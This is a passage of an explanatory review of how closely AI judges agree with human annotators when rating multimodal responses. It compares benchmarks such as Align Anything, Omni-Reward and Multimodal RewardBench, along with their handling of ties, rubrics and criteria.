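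Even a precise figure for agreement between the AI judge and humans would need to be compared with how often humans agreed with one another. In this study, people disagreed more with one another on every non-text task than on text, so their agreement with the AI judge would be expected to fall even if it handled pictures and sound as well as writing. The judge may also have made more errors on those tasks, but the published figures can't show whether it did.

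### What else changed with the medium

These results don't isolate the effect of modality, because the AI annotator, the prompts, the responses and sometimes the criteria changed along with it. The table below compares the details (7B means seven billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size).

| Task | AI annotator | Models that wrote the responses | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | GPT-4o | Alpaca, UltraLM, WizardLM, Llama 2 Chat from 7B to 70B | 4 |
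| TI2T | GPT-4o | LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, Llama 3.2 Vision, GPT-4o | 4 |
| TV2T | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-7B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 |
| TA2T | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2-Audio-7B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 |
| T2I | GPT-4o | two versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1-schnell, Chameleon-7B | 4 |
| T2A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | AudioLDM 2, Tango 2, Stable Audio Open | 5 |
| TI2TI | GPT-4o | Chameleon-7B | 6 |
| T2V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | CogVideo, CogVideoX-5B, Open-Sora, Pika | 7 |

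The number of criteria explains little of the difference in human agreement. Raters judged questions about images, video and audio on the same four criteria as plain text, yet their agreement on those questions was still at least 10 points lower. A longer list of criteria may make T2V harder, but it cannot explain why TI2T is harder than T2T.

The choice of responses matters more, because in TI2T, TV2T and TA2T the AI annotator was also one of the models that wrote the answers. If GPT-4o or Gemini favored its own answers, its agreement with people would have dropped on these three tasks but not on T2T, where neither model wrote answers. That drop could be mistaken for difficulty with mixed inputs. Repeating the comparison without the annotator's own answers could have ruled this out.

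Agreement, both among people and between people and AI, also depends on how close the two responses are in quality. Suppose annotators agree 90% of the time when one response is clearly better and 55% of the time when the two are close. Overall agreement would be 72.5% if half the pairs in a task had a clear winner, but 62% if only a fifth did. The difference between these hypothetical results is nearly as large as the gap between text and the other tasks, even though the example assumes no effect of modality.

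Closeness between the paired responses is a plausible cause for some tasks and an unlikely one for others, though this depends on how the researchers paired them. The T2T models range from small early ones to Llama 2 at 70B, so many text pairs could have had an obvious winner. The TI2TI responses were probably more alike, because they all came from one small model, Chameleon-7B. Video and audio pairs could also have had an obvious winner, because a pair might include Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open model with 7B parameters.

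Comparisons between text and video or audio are hard to interpret because the AI annotator also changes, so a lower figure might reflect Gemini's judgment in general rather than the modality. Comparisons among GPT-4o's four tasks avoid this particular problem.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* comes closer to a controlled test because it compares preferences between responses with identical content, judged once as text and once as audio, over 100 prompts. Although listening changed how people judged, audio preferences were as reliable as text preferences. The average of about nine raters reached an intraclass correlation of around 0.80 (equivalent to roughly 0.31 for a single rater). This is evidence that a change of medium need not lower human agreement when the content stays the same. The result may not extend to music or street noise, since speech is an easy case in which the words carry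 most of the content.

### What the written feedback was for

Ji and colleagues collected the feedback mainly for training. They trained a model on the dataset to write a critique and a refinement for any prompt and response. To improve a second model, they took one of its responses, had the feedback model suggest a refinement, added that to the prompt and had the second model answer again. They paired the new answer with the original, treated the new one as preferred, and trained on these pairs with DPO or a reward model.

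In the Align Anything tests, ordinary pairs, which record only a winner, gave disappointing results for some modalities, while pairs made from feedback improved results in all of them. DPO also did better with a smaller amount of written feedback than with ordinary pairs. The agreement table indicates that annotators often disagree about which picture or clip is better. If so, a single letter marking the winner is a noisy label, and a written reason carries more information per item.

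However, some of the evidence for these gains comes from AI judges. To check that the trained feedback model was necessary, the researchers compared its results with those from the untrained starting model. GPT-4o judged the text and image outputs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the audio and video outputs. Both models had also helped annotate the dataset. Among the benchmarks, GPT-4 scores the audio benchmark and the mixed text and image benchmark, and GPT-3.5 scores the video benchmark. If these models share a preference with the AI annotators, outputs that fit it would score higher even if people saw no improvement. The image-generation tests are less exposed to this problem because they use reward models trained on human comparisons.

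Ji and colleagues were more cautious about relying on an AI judge in another test. The example of the frightened person and the barking dog comes from this test's 164 questions, which each combine text with something to see and something to hear. Ten people answered each question in writing, explained their reasoning and listed two keywords for what they saw and two for what they heard. GPT-4 then scored each model's answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with theirs. The researchers used ten people because consensus becomes harder to reach as modalities are added and a single person's answer is more subjective. Since people did the seeing and hearing, GPT-4 only had to compare text, and the test did not depend on whether it can take in several media at once.

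### A judge trained for mixed output

When a response combines several media, someone also has to judge whether the picture fits the text or the sound fits the picture, which this arrangement could not do. Ji and colleagues call this fit modality synergy, and they trained a separate model to score it.

To get training data, the researchers had a language model answer instructions by writing text and calling on other models to make images, audio or video. Annotators saw one instruction and two responses, each in two media, and scored how well the parts of each response related to and enriched each other. The guidelines told them to ignore small flaws, to disregard the prompt when scoring, and to avoid giving both responses the same score unless they had to. The judge was Llama 3 8B, a text model, modified to output a single score. Another model, ImageBind, turned the pictures and sounds into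 lists of numbers that are comparable across media, and small networks called projectors translated these numbers for Llama. The researchers first trained only the projectors, then trained them together with Llama.

After training on 5,000 preferences, the judge agreed with human annotators 66.4% of the time, the only explicit percentage in the paper for agreement between an AI judge and people. This figure is hard to compare with the others because the judge was trained on the study's own labels for a single criterion, while GPT-4o and Gemini judged several criteria without such training. It also covers only mixed outputs, and the study has no matching figure for text alone, so it can't show whether agreement is lower for mixed outputs.

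Ji and colleagues consider 66.4% consistent with human agreement rates in similar studies, citing ImageReward, a study of images generated from text. A better comparison would be how often their own annotators agreed with each other on the same synergy pairs.

An inconsistent scale in the guidelines may have lowered both figures. The scale runs from 1 for outputs that enrich each other to 5 for outputs that contradict each other. But in the description of a score of 2, such outputs are less impressive than "the 5-point case", and under another note, responses with factual errors can score at most 4 because they cannot add information. Both make sense only if 5 is the best score. The mistake may be only in the printed version, but if annotators worked from the same wording, some probably used the scale backwards.

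The judge's scores also moved in an unexpected direction when the image generator changed. The researchers tested seven models as agents that wrote text and called on an image generator, first FLUX.1-schnell and then the older, weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the weaker generator, the average score for how well images followed instructions fell from 9.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the synergy judge's average score for text and image together rose from 0.45 to 0.56, with increases for all seven models. The two scores come from different prompts, but images that follow instructions less well should usually match the accompanying text less well too. The judge may have been rewarding some feature of the older generator's images. An error in the same direction for every model would do little harm to a ranking of the seven agents, but a developer who used the scores to choose an image generator could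 pick the worse one.

The same group, PKU-Alignment, has since extended its work on mixed outputs to longer conversations. Its *InterMT* dataset contains human preferences over exchanges in text and images, and comes with a benchmark for AI judges.

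## Do later benchmarks find the same fall, and does it follow the input or the output?

Ji and colleagues charted how often AI and people agreed but printed no percentages. Three later benchmarks give figures for each task. In all three, agreement varies widely between tasks, but the hard tasks differ from one benchmark to another, and none shows consistently lower agreement for prompts that combine media.

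### Understanding against generation

Pu and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, covering fifteen combinations of input and output. For each combination, they took 100 prompts, collected responses from four models and formed two pairs per prompt, giving 200 pairs per combination and 3,000 overall. People and judges could choose the first response, the second or a tie. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smaller Flash-Lite, and LearnLM 1.5 Pro, a version of Gemini tuned for teaching. Each judge labelled every pair three times, and the researchers used its majority verdict.

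The researchers tried three kinds of instruction. The simplest asked the judge to explain its reasoning and give one overall verdict, without set criteria. The second gave it a rubric of six criteria: relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness. The third added a checklist of points specific to each prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted these points, and people chose which to keep.

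All five judges agreed with people less often on generation than on understanding, whatever the instructions. Without criteria, the gap ranged from 5.8 to 10.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4. It was about the same size or larger with tied pairs excluded. With checklists, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 70.6% of understanding verdicts and 53.8% of generation verdicts, the highest figures for any single judge in that setting. (The averages in the paper's abstract, 66.55% and 53.37%, come from a majority vote of the five judges. The five individual figures average 61.2% and 47.1%.)

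Pu and colleagues suggest that models are best at judging tasks they can perform themselves. The pattern is less clear in the figures for individual tasks, which they give for three judges. Each pair of columns below shows agreement without criteria and then with checklists, counting ties.

| Task | GPT-4o | Checklist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Checklist | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
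| Text to text | 52.5 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 43.5 | 39.3 |
| Image to text | 73.0 | 67.3 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 67.5 | 59.8 |
| Video to text | 58.0 | 52.1 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 59.0 | 47.0 |
| Audio to text | 69.5 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 66.1 |
| Video and audio to text | 53.0 | 70.9 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| Text to image | 52.5 | 10.5 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Text to video | 56.0 | 25.4 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
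| Text to audio | 26.0 | 45.8 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| Image editing | 49.0 | 69.2 | 57.0 | 65.4 | 51.0 | 33.5 |
| Image to video | 42.0 | 43.3 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 43.5 | 48.3 |
| Image to audio | 68.0 | 10.1 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| Video editing | 78.0 | 3.1 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Video to audio | 38.0 | 38.7 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 41.0 | 38.3 |
| Audio to video | 58.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
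| Audio editing | 57.5 | 12.3 | 67.5 | 64.3 | 38.5 | 38.6 |

In *Align Anything*, people agreed with each other most on plain text, but here the judges do badly on it. Without criteria, all three judges agree with people 20 to 30 points more often on questions about pictures than on plain text. The choice of responses probably explains much of this gap. The text responses came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, all strong models, so many pairs were probably close in quality. The text models in *Align Anything* varied much more in strength.

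### How ties reverse the result for mixed input

Only one understanding task in the table, questions about a video together with its sound, combines media beyond the written question. All three judges do worse on this task than on questions about video or audio alone when they have no criteria, but better than on either when they have checklists. Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 48.5% to 72.6%, above its 65.8% on plain text.

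Most of the rise comes from a change in the human labels. Without criteria, each pair has one human verdict, on overall preference. With a rubric or checklist, the percentages are consistent with six human verdicts per pair, one for each criterion. People called 44% of the video-and-audio pairs ties overall, but only 22% of the verdicts on separate criteria were ties. Gemini almost never chose a tie on this task, so it could match at most about 56% of the overall verdicts and 78% of the verdicts on separate criteria. Where people did pick a winner, Gemini's agreement with them rose much less, from about 86% to about 92%.

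Those high figures also need correcting because the labels were lopsided. People picked the first response as the overall winner 81% of the time, so a judge that always picked the first would have scored nearly as well as Gemini. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. Pu and colleagues report how often people and judges made each choice, which is enough to calculate kappa for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Question about | Agreement, no criteria | Kappa | Agreement, checklist | Kappa |
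|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.0% | 0.16 | 65.8% | 0.41 |
| Video | 57.5% | 0.28 | 58.4% | 0.33 |
| Audio | 68.5% | 0.22 | 70.9% | 0.16 |
| Video and audio | 48.5% | 0.18 | 72.6% | 0.51 |

Without criteria, the four kappas are too close to tell apart with only 200 pairs per task. The 20 points by which mixed input appears to trail audio alone therefore mostly reflect the number of pairs that humans rated as ties. With checklists, mixed input has the highest kappa of the four. This is evidence against the claim that combining media in the prompt lowers agreement, but it covers only one task, whose 100 prompts all come from one dataset.

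### What rubrics and checklists do

Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement on understanding tasks rose from 60.5% without criteria to 69.4% with the rubric, but the criteria may not explain the whole rise because people were labelling different things in the two settings. The rubric and checklist settings are easier to compare because they have the same distribution of human labels. Adding the checklist raised Gemini's agreement by only 1.2 points on understanding and 0.8 on generation.

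Checklists improved agreement more when Gemini scored single responses from 1 to 5. On understanding tasks, it gave the same score as people 39.6% of the time with the rubric and 54.6% with the checklist. The other four judges gained between 2 and 4 percentage points. Pu and colleagues attribute Gemini's larger gain to its ability to follow long instructions, but Gemini also drafted the checklists, so they may have suited its way of judging.

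On generation tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators fell from 52.6% without criteria to 32.3% with the rubric and 30.3% with the checklist, because it began to call nearly everything a tie. With the checklist, it returned a tie on every verdict in image editing and video editing. Its scores on those tasks, 69.2% and 3.1%, are therefore just the shares of verdicts that people had called ties. The 66-point difference between them doesn't measure its ability to judge either medium.

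Pu and colleagues attribute the ties partly to criteria that don't fit the output, such as coherence, which means little for a soundtrack. When two responses were equally good on such a criterion, people tended to favor the one they preferred overall, while the judges called a tie. A developer who wants labels for each criterion would do better to choose the criteria separately for each medium, and to check how often the judge returns a tie before interpreting its agreement rate.

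### Does output matter more than input?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the output modality matters more than the input modality. In their chart of results with checklists, agreement is fairly even across input media but declines from text and image outputs to video and audio outputs. They attribute the decline to training data that consists mostly of text and images.

The pair comparisons in the long table only partly support this. The averages below are for the figures without criteria, which use one overall preference per pair.

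| Tasks grouped by | Medium | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Text | 61.2% | 60.5% | 58.1% |
| Output | Image | 50.8% | 54.5% | 48.8% |
| Output | Video | 58.6% | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| Output | Audio | 47.4% | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| Input | Text only | 46.8% | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| Input | Image | 58.0% | 61.0% | 54.9% |
| Input | Video | 58.0% | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Input | Audio | 61.8% | 61.0% | 55.2% |

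The researchers found that agreement is lowest on audio outputs for all three judges. But agreement on video outputs is higher than on images and close to that on text. With checklists, it is still higher on video than on images for both Gemini models. The input medium matters about as much as the output medium. The gap between the best and worst input medium is 15 points for GPT-4o, 12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 14, 9 and 12 for output. Among inputs, agreement is lowest on text-only prompts, the opposite of what a penalty for mixed input would produce.

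Agreement varies even more within a medium than between media. Among the four audio-output tasks, GPT-4o's agreement ranges from 26% to 68%. Lopsided labels explain some of the variation. In video editing, people preferred the second response in 86% of verdicts on separate criteria, so Gemini 1.5 Pro could reach 89.8% agreement largely by choosing the second response too. Its raw agreement is 24 points higher there than on plain text, but its kappa is similar, at about 0.45 compared with 0.41.

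Text-to-audio labels were also lopsided, but Gemini more often picked the opposite side. With the rubric, people picked the first recording in 63% of verdicts, while Gemini picked it in 37%. Gemini seems to have favored recordings that people liked less, perhaps those from a particular system.

### Nine tasks in Omni-RewardBench

Omni-RewardBench, the test set in *Omni-Reward*, gives a better estimate of how judges' agreement with people differs between media because each pair has a stated criterion. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria and labelled the responses. The researchers discarded 23% of items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences, leaving 3,725 pairs. This filtering probably raises agreement on every task, and it may remove more hard pairs from tasks where people disagree more.

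The earlier codes do not cover one of the nine tasks, generating a 3D object from text. The judge sees pictures of each object from several angles, so it only needs to understand images. In the table, each judge's first figure excludes tied pairs and its second includes them. The last column gives the number of pairs, including ties, inferred from the published percentages.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pairs |
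|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 86.9 / 78.2 | 85.3 / 74.1 | 88.3 / 76.7 | 417 |
| TI2T | 75.6 / 61.7 | 67.9 / 54.9 | 76.3 / 61.6 | 528 |
| TV2T | 77.1 / 69.3 | 75.3 / 60.5 | 78.7 / 67.0 | 443 |
| TA2T | 71.0 / 62.8 | 68.0 / 61.9 | no audio | 357 |
| T2I | 69.6 / 59.3 | 70.5 / 62.3 | 70.8 / 61.7 | 509 |
| T2V | 73.2 / 65.0 | 74.3 / 67.5 | 72.5 / 64.3 | 529 |
| T2A | 53.3 / 44.5 | 60.9 / 31.9 | no audio | 411 |
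| Text to 3D | 77.7 / 70.9 | 79.2 / 68.5 | 77.7 / 68.5 | 302 |
| Image editing | 73.9 / 69.9 | 72.0 / 65.5 | 72.5 / 65.9 | 229 |

When ties are excluded, text is clearly the easiest task here, which fits the human figures in *Align Anything*. Among the other tasks, also without ties, GPT-4o does better on understanding than on generation, averaging 74.6% and 69.5%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash does slightly better on generation, with 71.4% against 70.4% on understanding. Text to audio accounts for most of GPT-4o's lower average on generation.

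*Omni-Reward* reports that agreement without ties, averaged over the judges tested, was 52.6% on text to audio, 63.5% on text to 3D and 58.1% on image editing, compared with 78.4% on plain text. These averages include many small open models, some of which did very badly. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, scored 12.1% on image editing, where guessing would give 50%. For the three judges in the table, text to 3D is the best or second-best task after plain text, and image editing is slightly easier than text to image. Of these three tasks, only text to audio is also weak for the stronger judges.

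The overall scores can also mislead when comparing judges. The paper calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet the strongest commercial judge, with 66.5% overall when ties count, against 64.6% for GPT-4o. But Claude cannot process audio, so its average leaves out the two audio tasks. On the seven tasks both judges completed, GPT-4o averages 67.8%, which is higher than Claude's score.

Ties make the text-to-audio result look worse than it is. Only about 15 of the 411 pairs were ties in the human labels, yet allowing ties cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's agreement from 60.9% to 31.9%. Gemini must have stopped choosing the better recording on many pairs it had judged correctly when forced to choose.

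Even without ties, judges agreed with people little better than chance on generated sound. The recordings in each pair came from one system, Tango, so they may have been hard to tell apart. But the labels weren't simply noise, because training raised a judge's agreement with them. The researchers trained an open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, as a reward model on preferences about text, images and video. Its agreement on text to audio, without ties, rose from 54.8% to 66.4%, although the training set contained no preferences about audio. So at least part of the weakness came from how the judge formed a preference, which training on other media could improve.

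### Newer judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* tests more recent judges on responses from more recent generators. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks:

- text to image;
- image editing, with one to three pictures in the prompt;
- interleaved generation, where the response mixes text and pictures, as in an illustrated story;
- multimodal reasoning, where a model answers a question about pictures and may draw pictures while working it out.

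Each judge compares every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. Both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
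| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

Most of the 15 general-purpose models tested as judges agreed with human annotators less on text to image than on two tasks that mix more media. Twelve scored higher on interleaved generation, which mixes media the most because both the prompt and the response can contain text and pictures. Thirteen scored higher on image editing, which adds pictures to the prompt.

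The hardest task depends on the judge. Reasoning is GPT-4o's worst task, with agreement barely above guessing, but it is Gemini 3 Pro's best. Older judges struggle partly because they favor responses containing pictures. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 83.8% of reasoning pairs that had one picture in the prompt and only text in the responses. A fall that disappears with a better judge is weak evidence about the medium itself, or about how much people disagree over it.

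For the three generation tasks, the researchers first had nine AI judges label each pair in both orders, and discarded pairs where at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This filtering lowers the judges' scores by removing easy pairs, and it also affects the human figures.

Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, an average near the middle or a tied majority. They kept about half of the 5,900 annotated pairs, and on those the annotators agreed with one another 95.6% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because the researchers had selected for it, and partly because the annotation company reviewed disagreements and corrected some labels.

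GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the nine judges used for filtering, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL were not. The filter could slightly favor models outside the nine, because it removes pairs that all nine got right. But it cannot be the main reason for Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5, because that lead is widest on reasoning, a task for which the researchers describe no filtering by AI judges. They built the reasoning pairs differently, matching a response that all three annotators had marked as sound with one that had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

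Agreement depends more on how similar the two responses are than on the generation task. Gemini 3 Pro's three scores on the generation tasks are within 2 points of each other, but its agreement with people was 8 to 9 points lower when both responses came from the same model than when they came from different models. Agreement also varies with the content of the request. Within image editing, GPT-5 scored 71.1% on prompts with several pictures and 83.3% on edits that add written text, where a misspelling can settle the comparison.

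Training a judge on human preferences helps, but the training becomes outdated. EditReward, a reward model for image edits, reached 67.2% on edits of single pictures, compared with 57.8% for the general model it started from. ImageReward, trained on pictures from earlier generators, reached only 54.0% on text to image, probably because newer generators make different and subtler mistakes. A judge validated a year or two ago may therefore agree with annotators less often now, even if neither the judge nor the annotators have changed.

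### Scores published in 2026

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports that a small trained judge, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 77.0% on the same four tasks from this benchmark, against 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The judge describes the pictures, lists the claims in each response and checks them against its descriptions before scoring. Training rewarded it for correct verdicts and for keeping the same preference when the responses switched order.

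The 0.7-point lead is within sampling error even with 4,000 pairs, and the developers measured it themselves. Still, the result suggests that a judge doesn't need to be a very large model to reach this level. The evidence for the training-free procedure is weaker. The procedure raised the starting model's agreement by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on reasoning, but each was measured on 500 pairs, too few to establish gains of that size with much confidence.

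Another approach uses a model's internal state to score a response, instead of asking the model for a verdict. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 59.9% for such a probe on a 32-billion-parameter model, and 64.6% for the same model used as an ordinary judge. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76.3%, dates from late 2025, so current models may score higher.

### What can be compared across benchmarks

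GPT-5's accuracy on six multimodal reward benchmarks ranges from 50.1% to 87.1% in *You Only Judge Once* (2026). Two of the six ask for the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, so 50% may be a respectable score on those two. GPT-5 also leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 16 points on one benchmark but trails it by 18 on another. A drop between two published percentages therefore can't show the effect of a modality unless both come from the same benchmark.

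Overlap with training data can also raise a score. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in *VL-RewardBench* also appear in RLAIF-V, a public dataset of preferences between answers to questions about images. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the shared pairs, compared with 60–64% for models that had not seen them, but had no lead on the remaining pairs. The reward model in *Omni-Reward* was trained on 83,124 pairs from RLAIF-V, so memorization may explain part of its 76.3% score on *VL-RewardBench*.

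A safer comparison is to check whether one judge's agreement changes in the same direction between two tasks within each benchmark. The table shows this change, in percentage points, for GPT-4o, which appears in all three main benchmarks of this section. The figures count ties where the benchmark allows them, and those from Pu and colleagues are the ones without criteria.

| Change of task | Pu and colleagues | *Omni-Reward* | *Multimodal RewardBench 2* |
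|---|---|---|---|
| Text response: add a picture to the prompt | +20.5 | −16.4 | not tested |
| Image response: add a picture to the prompt | −3.5 | +10.5 | +4.7 |
| Text prompt: image response instead of text | 0.0 | −18.9 | not tested |
| Text prompt: video response instead of text | +3.5 | −13.2 | not tested |
| Text prompt: audio response instead of text | −26.5 | −33.7 | not tested |

Adding a picture to the prompt raises GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators in some tests and lowers it in others. If mixed input were itself a major difficulty, the changes in the first two rows should mostly be negative. These changes reflect the choice of prompts and responses at least as much as the added picture. Changing the response from text to an image or video clearly lowers agreement in only one of the two benchmarks that test it.

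Generated audio is the only change where agreement falls a lot in both benchmarks that include it, but this result has two weaknesses. GPT-4o needed a separate audio version to judge sound, so the comparison changes the judge as well as the medium. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which takes in sound directly, agreed with people 7 points more often on audio responses than on text in Pu and colleagues' test, but 24 points less often in Omni-RewardBench with ties excluded.

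## On which criteria do AI judges match people, and on which do they not?

AI judges come closest to human labels when one response has an obvious defect, such as a deformed hand in a picture or a wrong answer to a short question. They are much worse at spotting an error in a long answer, and AI judges often disagree with one another on matters of taste. Several of the studies that score criteria separately don't report how often people agree with each other on the same items, so some of the judges' results can't be compared with human agreement.

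### Following the prompt

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) gave an early breakdown by criterion for AI judges of images generated from text. Each item has a prompt and two images, one of which is better for a reason that human experts confirmed. For prompt adherence, the worse image might lack an object, show it in the wrong color or show too many copies of it. In the table, each judge's first figure excludes pairs that the judge called ties, and the second counts them as errors.

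| Judge | Prompt adherence | Safety | Visual defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% / 61.5% | 100.0% / 35.3% | 98.7% / 97.6% |
| GPT-4V | 67.0% / 66.1% | 97.6% / 26.5% | 96.5% / 90.4% |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% / 67.2% | 95.1% / 13.1% | 96.7% / 55.7% |
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1% / 47.3% | 41.3% / 18.8% | 93.5% / 67.3% |

(For three other judges, some published figures fall when ties are left out. That can't happen if ties count as errors, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.)

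No judge scored above about 70% on prompt adherence, even though a person can check it by looking for the objects and counting them. HPS-v2.1, a small scoring model trained on people's choices between images, did as well as the large commercial models when ties were excluded. These judges are now old. The newer Gemini 3 Pro matched annotators on 74.4% of text-to-image pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, but those labels record overall preference, not prompt adherence alone.

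The researchers also trained an image generator separately on feedback from each of six judges, then had people rank the results from 1 (best) to 6. On prompt adherence, the generator trained with HPS-v2.1 came first, with an average rank of 2.35. The one trained with GPT-4o came second at 2.50, and the one trained with the open model InternVL came last at 3.05, even though InternVL had judged more pairs correctly than GPT-4o (67.6% versus 62.5%). A lead of a few percentage points on a criterion is therefore a poor guide to which judge will train the better generator.

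### Correctness

*Multimodal RewardBench* (February 2025) allows an unusually direct comparison between correctness and other reasons for preferring an answer. For each question about a picture, three experts marked two long answers as right or wrong, then said which was better. Pairs with one right and one wrong answer went into a test of correctness, and the rest went into a test of general preference. Both tests used prompts from the same two datasets and answers from the same six models.

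All three experts gave an answer the same mark for correctness 75% of the time, which means that any two of them agreed about 83% of the time. In pilot rounds, these figures were 61% and 74%, partly because the instructions were vague. Agreement improved because new instructions told the experts to count serious omissions as errors and to ignore points they couldn't settle from the picture, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

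The other categories mostly use answer keys from existing datasets. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of long answers | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| General preference | 67.8% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| College-level knowledge | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| Coding | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
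| Social bias | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% |
| Toxicity | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Short visual questions | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| All | 72.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% |

The best judges reached 72% overall. Five open models did worse, and their reasoning scores were close to chance, at 50–56% on mathematics and 49–54% on coding. Newer judges have improved on reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro reached 79.5% on the reasoning pairs in the benchmark's second edition, although these differ from the pairs in the first.

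All eight judges matched people less often on correctness than on general preference. For the three in the table, the gap is 4 to 6 points, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to 5. The eight results also aren't independent, because every judge judged the same pairs. A real gap is plausible, though, because a judge can often match a general preference by favoring the fuller or better organized answer, but on correctness it has to find the mistake.

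Much of the spread seems to come from how hard the mistake is to find. On short visual questions, the wrong response is just a different option or number, so a judge that can answer the question can pick the correct response. On knowledge and mathematics, both responses are worked solutions from the same model, which removes most differences in style. On coding pairs, the judge has to work out what a piece of code would draw and compare that with a picture.

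Correctness is harder to settle when no answer key exists. In *EmoPrefer*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked which of two written descriptions, covering things like facial expression, gesture and tone of voice, better captured the emotional state of a person in a video. Three students of affective computing (the study of emotion by computer) labelled the pairs after a screening test that compared their answers with the shared verdicts of eight outsiders. Any two of the students agreed on 69.3% of pairs excluding ties and 59.2% including them.

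The best judge, the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, agreed with the human labels on 67.3% of pairs without ties, compared with 61.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60.8% for GPT-4.1. Gemini changed its verdict on about 35% of pairs when the order of the descriptions was reversed, compared with 21% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

Lian and colleagues scored the judges only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, so human agreement on those pairs is 100%, not the 69.3% they treat as the upper limit for a judge. The published percentages imply that 574 of the 1,368 videos met this condition, 11 of them labeled as ties. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 2 points below the 69.3% limit, but it still missed about a third of the pairs on which three people agreed. It therefore misses much of what people notice, and it would probably do worse on the pairs that divided the annotators.

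### Safety

The safety category of *Multimodal RewardBench* combines two different tests. The first uses questions about a photograph of a person, such as whether he or she is rich or poor, and the right response is "unclear". The second uses questions about whether a meme is mean. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.5% on the photographs and 58.2% on the memes, so an average safety score would not reflect its performance on either test.

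Two small open judges scored only about 20% on the photographs, far below chance, which means they consistently favored the answer that jumped to a conclusion. A model trained on their labels would learn to jump to conclusions too. On the memes, no judge scored above 61%. The meme labels come from an older dataset, and the benchmark gives no figure for human agreement, so people might also disagree about some of the supposed errors.

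In *MJ-Bench*, GPT-4o named a winner on about a third of the safety pairs, was right every time, and called the rest ties. Its safety accuracy is therefore 100% if ties are excluded and 35.3% if they count as wrong. Some of those ties may be defensible. The researchers made many of the pairs by generating one image from a harmful prompt and another from the same prompt with its one or two most harmful words deleted. Two such images could look much alike, though experts did check them.

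Gemini Ultra often gave ties, picking a winner in only about 14% of the safety pairs, but its feedback was still useful for training. People ranked the generator trained on it best for safety, with an average rank of 1.64, compared with 1.89 for the generator trained on GPT-4o's feedback.

The benchmark's bias test shows the judge images of people who differ in features such as age, race and gender, each with the same job description. The judge should score them all alike. LLaVA-1.5-7B did best, at 83.7%, while GPT-4o scored 65.8%. But LLaVA's accuracy on prompt adherence was close to chance, and only 22.0% when ties counted as errors. The model probably did well on bias because it gave most images similar scores, whatever they showed.

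Detailed instructions can also make safety verdicts worse. In one case that Pu and colleagues describe, the checklist was meant to allow for an image of a gun with no harmful content, but Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the gun itself as harmful and marked the response down for trustworthiness.

### Visual defects and visual taste

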